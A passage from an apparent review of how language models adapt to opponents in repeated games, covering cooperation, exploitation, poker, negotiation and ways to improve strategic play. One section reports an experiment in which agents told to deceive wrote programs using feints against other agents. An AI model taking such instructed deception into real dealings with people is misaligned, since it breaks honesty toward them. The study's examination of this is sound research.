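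These losses favour patience. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner has just defected with 20 rounds left, and the model can't tell whether this was a slip or a permanent change. Cooperating once more loses 1 point if the change is permanent, and the model can tell which it was from the partner's next move. If it was a slip, defecting for good would earn 5 points and then 1 in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of 24 instead of the 60 from continued cooperation. Since the model risks 1 point to avoid losing 36, it should cooperate once more unless it is more than 97% sure that the change is permanent.

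A total score can hide both mistakes. If an opponent defects for 25 rounds and then cooperates unconditionally for 25, a player who always defects earns 150 without adapting, while tit-for-tat, which responds to the change, earns 101.

### Reactions to a defection

The same problem affects an early result with GPT-4. Akata and colleagues had it play ten rounds against an agent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and never again, and it remained unforgiving in nearly all versions of the prompt. Because the agent never retaliated, GPT-4 earned 90 points this way, more than the 72 it would have earned by forgiving the agent at once. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

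Akata and colleagues found a clearer failure in a coordination game. Two players earn points only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one, worth 10 points to the player who prefers it and 7 to the other. The scripted partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched the partner in only half the rounds and averaged 5 points per round. It would have averaged 8.5 if it had alternated with the partner.

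Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described each possible outcome of the previous round to the models and asked for their next move, 50 times per outcome. The two options had neutral names, L and R. A model's answers make up a complete strategy, so researchers can calculate how it would fare against an opponent the model never met.

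The table does this for four of the models, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. "Exploited" means one player defected while the other cooperated. The last two columns give the long-run loss per round against a partner who has switched to always defecting and against a tit-for-tat partner who defected once by mistake.

| Model | Cooperates after the partner exploited it | Cooperates after it exploited the partner | Cooperates after mutual defection | Loss, partner has turned | Loss, partner slipped once |
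|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | 0.43 | 0 |

GPT-4o protects itself perfectly against a partner that has switched to defecting, but never returns to cooperation after a slip. Llama 3.3 recovers from a slip after losing about 3 points on average, but keeps offering cooperation to a constant defector. GPT-5, the fifth model, played a strategy between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. A strategy that looks back only one round cannot tell a slip from a lasting change, so these figures describe a model's tendencies. A model could do better in a real match, with the full history in its context.

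Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ran matches in which the opponent actually changed. They first entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played 20 times. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, but accumulated wins more slowly against strategies that adapt.

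When a cooperative opponent started defecting midway, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues measure how fast a player adapts by the number of rounds it takes to recover. This measure is doubtful, because a player gives up a point each time it returns to cooperating with an opponent who keeps defecting.

They also tested ten people. In the introduction, they write that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in their results the models recovered faster, taking 3.7 rounds on average compared with 5.4 for people. The measured figures are the better guide, but some of them seem inconsistent. The models are reported to have cooperated in 66.8% of rounds after the switch and earned an average payoff of 4.01. If both figures refer to the same rounds, that is impossible, since a player who cooperates that often can earn at most 3.66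 a round. Because of this problem and the small number of people tested, the experiment does not establish who adapts faster.

### Changing how long the game lasts

Testers can also change how much future the players have. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability w, so that it lasts 1/w rounds on average. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round. A player who always defects earns 5 once and 1 a round after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

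3/w ≥ 5 + (1/w − 1)

which simplifies to w ≤ 1/2. So mutual cooperation can survive when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but at 75% a player does better to defect.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested all three values in evolutionary tournaments. The main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models. Everyone played everyone else, and after each phase high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the chance of ending and the match history. The table shows how often the newer models cooperated.

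| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

At 75%, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16 of the 24 by the last phase, while GPT-4o mini died out. Their average scores per move were close, at 2.207 and 2.171, but the rule for copying players squared each strategy's relative score, which magnified small differences. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so nobody knows how much the populations would vary between runs. The gap in cooperation at 75% is probably too large to be due to chance.

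But Gemini was responding to a number in its prompt. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so players have almost no opponent behaviour to learn from. The longer tournaments are better evidence of adaptation to opponents, because one of the classical players was a small Bayesian program. It kept a probability for each of four simple strategies the opponent might be using, updated these after every move, and played the best response to the most likely one. With the newer models and a 10% chance of ending after each round, this program grew from 2 copies to 7, while GPT-4o mini reached 3 and Gemini stayed at 2.

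Pal and colleagues varied the chance of the game ending from 1% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as it rose, as theory predicts, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not change. Llama's strategy was grim trigger, which is an equilibrium at all the values they tried. The strategies of Gemini and GPT-5 were not, so some opponent could earn more against either model than a copy of that model would. A model can therefore adjust in the expected direction and still be easier to exploit than one that does not adjust.

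Players also have a reason to change their play when they know which round is last. Defecting in that round is best whatever the other player does, because no one can punish it afterwards. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Pal and colleagues had all five models play ten-round matches with a known end. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match and in no earlier round. The other four models never defected, so they missed a gain that was available against any opponent.

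Deadlines also matter in less abstract conflicts. Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), observed frontier models making the decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Earlier work, which mostly reasoned about how AI might affect deterrence or surveyed people about it, raised the concern that shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling on which stability depends. A simulation can test this by giving the same model the same opponent with and without a deadline. But nobody can calculate the best move in such a crisis, so a tester could show that the deadline changed the model's play but not whether the play got better. Even showing a change would take more than a few games, since a model's choices can vary from run to run.

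### Changing the payoffs and labels

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) compares how six models play standard games and altered versions of them. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. They played against scripted opponents and copies of themselves, with 16 rounds in each game of the prisoner's dilemma and 24 in each game of rock-paper-scissors. Each pairing usually played five games.

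One version of the prisoner's dilemma kept the payoffs but renamed the actions after those in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Most models played much as before, but Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to settle on a good response. Another version used the stag hunt's payoffs, under which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and the best outcome for each player. Many models moved towards cooperation, some only after several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often kept to the safer choice and earned less.

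The altered rock-paper-scissors is a harder test. Wins and losses between rock and paper counted triple, while the other pairings kept their usual value. One might expect good players to choose paper more often. But in equilibrium a player chooses rock and paper 20% of the time each and scissors 60% of the time. Against that mix, every move averages 0:

- Rock: 0.2 × (−3) + 0.6 × 1 = 0
- Paper: 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0
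- Scissors: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = 0

Many models stayed close to the equal mix of the ordinary game. That mix was unbeatable under the old payoffs, but it is easy to exploit under the new ones: an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.67 a round against it. Two copies of a model that makes this mistake still average 0 against each other, so a tester who looks only at their scores would miss it.

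The models did find patterns in the ordinary game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 made the largest gains against an opponent that repeated a cycle of moves. But all models scored near zero against an opponent that countered the model's most frequent move. The second result matters more for security, because an intruder is unlikely to keep repeating a cycle that loses.

Georgousis and colleagues also report how early each model understood its opponent, defined as the first round after which the model earns at least as much as the opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. This measure makes some sense in rock-paper-scissors, but in the prisoner's dilemma a player who always defects never earns less than its opponent, so it counts as having understood every opponent from the first round. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often met this definition in round 1 against an opponent that always defected, before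 they could have observed its play. Both also tended to defect against copies of themselves, so the early result probably reflects a habit of defecting.

Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs in eleven steps, raising what a player gave up by cooperating from nothing to the full size of the benefit it produced. GPT-5 moved from Forgiver to almost constant defection. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to Forgiver until the last step, where cooperating no longer brought any net benefit, and then switched to tit-for-tat.

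### Equilibrium play without extra training

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is more optimistic and claims that reasoning agents can reach equilibrium play in repeated games without extra training. The proof extends a classic result about players who assign a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using and best-respond to those beliefs. In Kang's version, the agent samples one strategy according to these probabilities and best-responds to that one. As evidence accumulates, its samples settle on the opponent's true strategy. If all players reason this way, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

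The proof needs strong assumptions. The game never ends, and everyone observes every action. Each agent starts with a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one, and play must provide enough evidence to tell them apart. Kang also excludes, roughly, the games without an equilibrium in pure strategies. These include rock-paper-scissors and the earlier two-server example, so the theorem does not cover a basic problem in network defence.

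A change of opponent makes the second assumption harder to meet. Suppose an agent considers only two possible partners, one who cooperates 99% of the time and one who defects 99% of the time. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds that it faces the cooperative partner by 99, and each defection divides them by 99. After 100 cooperative rounds, the agent needs to see 100 defections before it considers the two equally likely. If it loses 1 point in each of those rounds, it loses about 100 points in total. The agent can react sooner only if the possibilities it considers include partners who change their behaviour.

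Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, playing against a copy of itself in five games. Kang ran 20 matches of 200 rounds for each combination of game and method, and scored rounds 161 to 180. In one experiment, any equilibrium counted as a success. In the other, both agents received a prompt with a description of a particular cooperative equilibrium and an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it.

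| Method | Rounds at any equilibrium | Rounds at the described equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses directly | 0% to 64.5%, depending on the game | 0% in all five games |
| Model predicts the opponent's next move, then chooses | 100% in all five games | 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, 0% in the other four |
| Model picks a possible opponent strategy and plans ahead | 87.8% to 100% | 92.5% to 98% |

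The plain model did badly, so the success came from the prompting and planning procedures around it. The first experiment was also lenient, because in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted as success, and a pair failed only in rounds where the two copies chose differently. In the second experiment, the agents had to follow an equilibrium given in the prompt, which is easier than finding one. An operator may therefore be able to improve strategic play with a better procedure, without retraining the model. These experiments did not test such an agent against a different system or one that changes its rule.

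### Why the results disagree

Two of these studies tested Claude Sonnet 4 on mathematically the same game and got opposite results. Pal and colleagues used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in their first experiment. Georgousis and colleagues used 6, 4, 2 and 1, which adds one point to every outcome and changes no incentive. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Claude always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so two copies of it would have cooperated indefinitely. When Georgousis and colleagues matched copies against each other, the copies tended to defect, and the version that reasons at length before answering defected most persistently.

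The difference probably comes from how the testers prompted the model. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation and avoided the usual language of the game. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost constantly, although the original prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points. An operator should therefore test with the prompt and reasoning settings that the deployed system will use.

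The choice of opponents can also change the conclusion. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested the older models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 played much like grim trigger when the opponent's chance of defecting was 30% or higher, but switched abruptly to constant cooperation below that. Llama 2 was adapting, but the change lowered its score, because a random opponent never rewards cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperative move loses 1 + α points on average compared with defecting, where α is the opponent's chance of cooperating, so Llama 2 cooperated most where it lost the most points by doing so. Against tit-for-tat, the same cooperation would have raised its score.

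Rankings also depend on the game. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues estimated how many steps of reasoning such as "what will the other player expect me to do" best explained each model's choices in games played only once. In their basic competitive game, GPT-o1 scored 4.74 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.08. In their basic game of mixed motives, which has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma above, GPT-o1 scored 0.14 and DeepSeek R1 scored 2.72. The scores therefore reflect how a model reasons about an opponent it has never observed.

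*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperation varies across both providers and model generations. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated more than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The newer version had a higher average score per match against win-stay, lose-shift (37.7 versus 29.3) but a lower one against grim trigger (21.9 versus 24.6). A result for one version is weak evidence about the next, so the operator has to repeat the test after every model update.

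A model can fail because it mispredicts what its opponent will do, or because it predicts correctly and still chooses badly. Its moves and score alone don't show which happened. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separates the two by also asking the model for the opponent's most likely strategy.

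## Checking whether a model understands its opponent, and improving it

A model that beats its opponent may have learned how the opponent chooses its moves, or it may have a simple habit that happens to win, such as always playing paper against a player who favours rock. The two cases look the same until the opponent changes strategy. A model that can predict the opponent can then find a new reply, while a model with only a habit has to start learning again.

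Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, break each decision into steps that a tester can check separately:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

The model uses the history, which is the record of both players' moves and payoffs so far, to forecast the probability of each possible next move by the opponent. It then works out the best response to that forecast and acts. Its payoff depends on the opponent's actual move. A tester who wrote the opponent's rule can compare the forecast with the true probabilities, and can check with arithmetic alone whether the action fits the forecast.

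The payoff alone can hide errors in the earlier steps. When the opponent has only two possible moves, a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast can have the same best reply, so a model can play perfectly with very poor forecasts. GPT-4 had the opposite problem in Akata and colleagues' coordination game. It could predict that its partner would alternate between the two options, but it kept choosing its own favourite.

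The tester has to ask the model for its forecast in order to check it, and the written answer may not be what led to the move. These tests can therefore show whether a model's outputs are accurate and consistent with one another, but not how the model reached them.

### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues used a repeated game in which a seeker and a hider each choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker gains 1 if the actions match and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. Choosing at random with equal odds averages 0 against any opponent, so a model with a clearly negative average did worse than random choice.

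The model played six scripted opponents. One chose at random with a fixed bias, one used Q-learning, and one used win-stay, lose-shift. The other three were learners that reasoned about the model to different depths. The level-0 learner estimated how often the model chose each action. The level-1 learner treated the model as a level-0 learner and predicted its next action, and the level-2 learner allowed for both lower levels. Because these learners were programs, the testers could read the exact probability of their next action and their current belief about what the model would do.

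In live play, each model met each opponent for 20 matches of 50 rounds. Larger Qwen2.5 models did not do better against the level-2 learner. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged −4.9 a match as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model averaged −13.0 and −16.1. The largest model therefore won only 34% to 37% of rounds, so the opponent was predicting the model better than the model predicted it.

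More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-OSS-20B, playing as the hider, chose well in 48.4% of rounds at its low reasoning setting, 47.0% at medium and 47.7% at high. Some comparisons between models and settings mix older and newer runs that used different software and prompts, so small differences mean little.

Another option is to have the model write down the opponent's likely strategy and next action, and the best reply, before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's score against the level-2 learner by 9.0 per match when it played as hider (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1), but its gain of 1.7 as seeker could be due to chance. The same format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent by about 27 as seeker and 32 as hider.

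A separate check of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B shows how writing out the steps can go wrong. As hider, the model wrote a best response that fitted its forecast in 959 of 1,000 decisions. As seeker, it did so in just 394, although a seeker only has to copy the action it expects from the opponent. The final action always matched the written response, so the error lay in the step from forecast to best response. An operator could fix that step with a line of code.

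### Supplying the opponent's beliefs

Xie and colleagues tested forecasts separately from play by giving models recorded matches, in which a forecast cannot affect what happens next. They measured error as the average squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. A forecaster that always answers 50% is a useful benchmark.

With the opponent's exact rules in the prompt, GPT-5.4 could calculate the probability of the next action almost perfectly. The researchers then withheld the rules and tested it on the 54 decisions that followed the opening rounds of six recorded ten-round matches. In one condition the prompt contained GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in the other it contained the actual belief.

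| | Own estimate | True belief supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Chose the best action | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

Beliefs copied from other matches led to worse choices than the true beliefs did, so the content of the belief mattered. But the true belief is very easy to use. If the opponent is the seeker and expects the model to choose the first action, the seeker will probably choose the first action too, so the model should choose the second. A model can follow that rule without understanding how the opponent formed its belief. The sample is also small, with 54 decisions from only six matches, and Xie and colleagues did not test whether the improvement carries over to live play.

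GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to infer beliefs from the history. In 24 other recorded matches, its estimates of the opponent's belief had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 from always answering 50%. Asking for the belief as well as the forecast barely changed the forecast error (0.059, compared with 0.064 for the forecast alone, a difference that could be due to chance). A predictor trained specifically on this game had a forecast error of 0.019 from the same histories, so the histories contained useful information that GPT-5.4 failed to extract.

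In an earlier pilot, all 54 of GPT-5.4's choices fitted its own forecasts, so its weakness is in forecasting from the history. Qwen2.5-7B, as seeker, failed both at forecasting and at making choices that fitted its forecasts.

### Sound play and exploitation in poker

Poker tests both sound play, which means losing little even to a near-perfect opponent, and exploitation, which means winning a lot from a weak one. A single score may not distinguish these abilities. Safe exploitation, covered earlier, tries to combine them.

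A table of players with mixed ability measures both at once. In Singla and colleagues' tournament, seven models played 1,000 hands in 50 sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 15,730 chips ahead and Grok 4 finished 3,705 ahead. The other five lost chips, and Kimi K2 accounted for 65% of their losses. A table without such a weak player might have produced a different ranking. Luck also affected the results. Claude's session results had a standard deviation of about 715 chips, which gives its total a standard error of roughly 5,000.

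Singla and colleagues also scored nine skills, including bet sizing, bluffing and reading opponents. Grok had the highest average and the highest score for reading opponents, while Claude ranked only fifth on average. The rank correlation between skill scores and chip totals was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with seven models. The skill scores may miss something that wins chips, or the chip totals may be too noisy. The score for reading opponents depends partly on how other language models rated the players' written reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with an opponent's true probabilities.

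Matches against a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play, test the soundness of a model's play alone. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested language models against the solver-based agent GTO Wizard in two-player no-limit hold'em. The table gives average results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Folding every hand loses 750, as in the limit game.

| Model | Plain prompt | With written skills |
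|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (XHigh setting) | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |

Slumbot, a strong poker program from before the era of language models, lost 194 a hand to the same agent. With a plain prompt, the language models did about as well as Slumbot or somewhat better, and with written skills they lost less than half as much as Slumbot did. The gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is the least certain of the three.

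The skills are texts and tables written by experienced poker players. They cover about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand, with a table of recommended frequencies for each situation in the first betting round. An ordinary program reads the state of the hand, selects the relevant passages and narrows the choice to reasonable actions, from which the model picks one. No solver runs during play, but the experts had spent years studying solver-based theory, so much of the improvement comes from knowledge that people prepared in advance. But Li and colleagues report that the rules alone do not make a strong player.

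The program helps partly because it reads the cards correctly. In one hand with a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but described its hand as a king and a queen without a pair. A model that misreads its own cards will misjudge the opponent too, so a tester should check that the model has the situation right before judging its forecasts. The program uses only the current hand, not how a particular opponent has played over many hands, so it makes the model's play sounder but doesn't help the model find that opponent's weaknesses.

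### Scoring every decision

Winning or losing a hand doesn't reliably show whether a player made good decisions. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, therefore scored every decision of three fairly small models (12 to 14 billion parameters) in five games, including two miniature forms of poker. After each action, they asked the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or other hidden state, using a separate call that did not show the model its action.

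Kingston and colleagues compared each model's stated belief with the one that follows from Bayes' rule if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. On average, the models would have had to move 25% to 29% of their probability to match it. They then checked whether each model's action was a best response to its own stated belief, and found that it was in 39% to 53% of cases, compared with about 37% for random choice. In the games where a model's actions varied with the situation at all, Qwen did 19 percentage points better than chance and Mistral 17, while OLMo did 4 points worse.

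In 10 of 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model made the same move whatever it held, although the equilibrium player varied its moves. This was partly due to the settings, because the main runs always used the model's most probable answer. Constant play became less common when Kingston and colleagues allowed slight randomness or gave the models a memory of earlier play.

A belief that matches the equilibrium belief can still be wrong about a particular opponent. In Kuhn poker, one of the five games, the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and either can then bet one more chip. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. An equilibrium opponent has the king 75% of the time, so calling loses 2 chips 75% of the time and wins 2 chips 25% of the time. That is an average loss of 1 chip, the same as folding.

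One of the test opponents always bets. Its bet reveals nothing about its card, so it has the king only 50% of the time, and calling breaks even on average. A player who knows this saves a chip on average by calling instead of folding, but the player's correct belief is 25 percentage points away from the equilibrium belief, about as far off as the models' beliefs are on average. The score therefore measures whether a model's beliefs would be correct against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy. To find out whether the model has noticed that an opponent plays badly, a tester has to compare the model's beliefs with that opponent's actual strategy, as Xie and colleagues did.

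### Games in which players read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that chooses its moves, and each program can read the other's code before it acts, so the model no longer has to infer the opponent's rule from a few moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by replacing only its own.

This makes cooperation possible even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, two copies earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. The arrangement is fragile, though, because an extra space in one copy would make both defect.

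Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. o4-mini was right 88.0% of the time with comments removed and class names hidden, and 84.2% of the time with every name in the code replaced by meaningless text, so it was not simply recognising famous strategies by name. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. All models did worse on programs that make random choices.

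The question covers only one very simple opponent and needs only a yes-or-no answer, but it tests the forecasting step directly, and these models did well. GPT-5.4's trouble in hide-and-seek may therefore come more from inferring the opponent's rule than from applying it. This also fits its near-perfect calculations when it had the opponent's rules.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs for repeated matches of ten stages each. At every stage, the agents wrote new programs after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results so far, and the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception, and some to deceive when that would increase their payoff.

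The agents changed their programs in response to what they read. Those told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation and copied the opponent's approach more than the others did. Only the agents told to deceive used feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The experiment used one underlying model and ten runs of each pairing, so it can't show how well a better programmer would deceive a weaker one.

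### Simulating the opponent before acting

If a model fails to use the history of a game to play well, a program around it can help. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in repeated negotiations. In one game, a seller whose costs are 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. They first let two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times with a full record of the earlier rounds. In most pairings of negotiating styles, results in the last five negotiations were about the same as in the first five, so access to the history was rarely enough to improve them.

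The method is a version of fictitious play. A second model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. The agent drafts five strategies with a first message for each. It simulates the rest of the negotiation for each draft and sends the message that led to the best result.

The table shows the gain over the plain model in the bargaining game, measured in the study's reward points and averaged over ten runs. "Rating" means a model judged the drafts without simulating anything. Most uncertainties are between 1 and 3 points.

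| Model and role | Longer thinking | Rating | Opponent simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | – | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | – | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulation did best in every row, but with Qwen3 as seller, nearly all of the gain came from drafting several messages and rating them. For Claude, the differences between the methods were within the margin of error. When Llama 3.3 moved second in another game, where players trade resources, it did better by imagining the whole negotiation in a single answer than by using the separate opponent model.

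The main drawback is the extra computation. An agent that moves second in a ten-turn negotiation makes at most five moves. Simulating five drafts to the end before each move takes up to 100 simulated turns in total, although the five simulations for each move can run at the same time.

The forecasts also have to be accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the error in a draft's simulated reward is at most the sum of the opponent model's errors at each remaining turn. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 at each of four turns can shift the simulated reward by 0.2, enough to reverse the ranking of two drafts with similar rewards. The opponent model became more accurate as negotiations accumulated.

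An opponent may also be able to exploit the method. The opponent model is designed to imitate average past behaviour, and it is prompted to predict reactions that favour the agent when it is unsure. The buyer in the earlier supplier example used fictitious play too, and the supplier exploited it by first building up a good record. Liu, Wang and colleagues' agent beat opponents that used three other methods of adapting, but none of those opponents was tasked with misleading it.

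### Keeping several hypotheses

A single average hides a change in behaviour, so an agent can instead keep several explanations and drop those that fail. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o propose hypotheses such as "the opponent counters my last move" and predict the next move under the best three. Each hypothesis has a value V between −1 and 1, which the program updates after every round:

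V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, that takes four correct predictions in a row, and a single wrong one always pushes V back below the threshold. So the agent quickly detects when an opponent with a simple rule changes it. But an opponent who randomises will repeatedly push even the right hypothesis below the threshold, and all the scripted opponents in the rock-paper-scissors test followed predictable rules.

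Liu, Zhang and Wen compared an agent that only kept hypotheses with one that also reviewed past rounds and revised its strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the first agent often predicted the opponent's next move but did not consistently act on the prediction. The second had the highest average score against every opponent, though the two were about equal against players who repeated one move. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, the first agent got stuck in mutual defection, while the second returned to cooperation.

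The reason for that recovery is unclear. The review step measures regret against the opponent's actual last move. With the paper's payoffs, an agent that cooperated with a cooperator has a regret of 4, because defecting would have earned 10 instead of 6. An agent that defected always has a regret of 0. The formula therefore favours defection, so the cooperation presumably came from GPT-4o's own reasoning about later rounds.

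The extra machinery needs several model calls per round and doesn't always improve results. In the prisoner's dilemma, plain GPT-4o did better than both agents against grim trigger and against two other language models. All these results are averages of only five runs.

### Fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by training it further on 9,600 decisions from recorded hide-and-seek matches, each labelled with the best reply to what the opponent actually did. Against the level-2 learner, its average score rose by 15.8 points a match as seeker, to +2.3, and by 13.2 points as hider, to −1.2.

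These large gains bring the model only to about 0, the score of a player who tosses a coin. Training may only have removed a pattern that the opponent had been exploiting. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not trained against, the model scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

Another version of the training also included the opponent's strategy and next action. In six recorded matches, it reduced the forecast error from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering 50% would have given a lower error, 0.052. The forecasts were still this poor even though play had improved in both roles.

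Training directly on the opponent's true probabilities worked much better, cutting the error from 0.081 to 0.010, as long as the prompt stated the opponent's type and settings. When Xie and colleagues removed that information in another set of matches, the trained model's error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained the model further, leaving the information out of half the examples. When tested without the information, this model had about a third less error than one given the same amount of further training with the information always included. However, its forecasts against the level-0 learner were worse, and the researchers did not test these forecasters in live play.

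Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts, had a similar limit. One model scored 38.3 as seeker and 33.4 as hider, out of a possible 50, against an opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift. But it scored about 1 against the level-2 learner and lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles. In another run, training made the parts of the model's answers agree with one another more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were worse than always answering 50%.

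The method also needs data that few operators have. The true probabilities came from simulated opponents, and nobody can look them up for a real intruder or rival. An operator can train on simulated opponents, but should then test the result against opponents that were not used in training.

### Choosing which model to field

An operator can also choose among several models instead of changing them. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in five games. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, earned the most in a contest between two firms that choose how much to produce. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the smallest, matched or beat all the others in an auction and in Chicken, a game where each player can dare or give way and both do badly if both dare.

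Related models can behave very differently. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of its rounds of Chicken, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. Swapping one model for another can change how much risk the operator's system takes, even with the same prompt.

Telling the models apart takes many runs. In all five games, the number of differences a test could detect between models kept rising until about 150 runs per pairing. Many of the experiments described above used 5 to 20.

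Mammadli and colleagues then tested programs that learn during play which model to use. The best was Thompson sampling, which keeps an uncertain estimate of each model's results, draws a random value from each estimate and picks the model with the highest draw. In the production game against fixed opponents, it scored 39.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 43.0 for choosing the best model for each opponent with hindsight. When running costs were also counted, using Llama 3.1 8B throughout was better than Thompson sampling.

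When both sides chose their models this way, versions of Thompson sampling designed for changing opponents did worse than the ordinary version. In the production game, ordinary Thompson sampling earned 47.1, a version that used only recent rounds earned 33.2, and one that gradually discounted older rounds earned 27.5. A likely reason is that 300 rounds spread over ten models leave only about 30 for each, so discarding any of them makes the estimates much less reliable. Letting a language model choose earned 19.6 and cost about 15 times as much as ordinary Thompson sampling.

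The models in these tests saw only the current round, so all the adaptation came from choosing between models. When there are few encounters to learn from, an operator will probably do better by comparing the models beforehand against a range of likely opponents and using the best one throughout.

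## Testing AI attackers against active defenders

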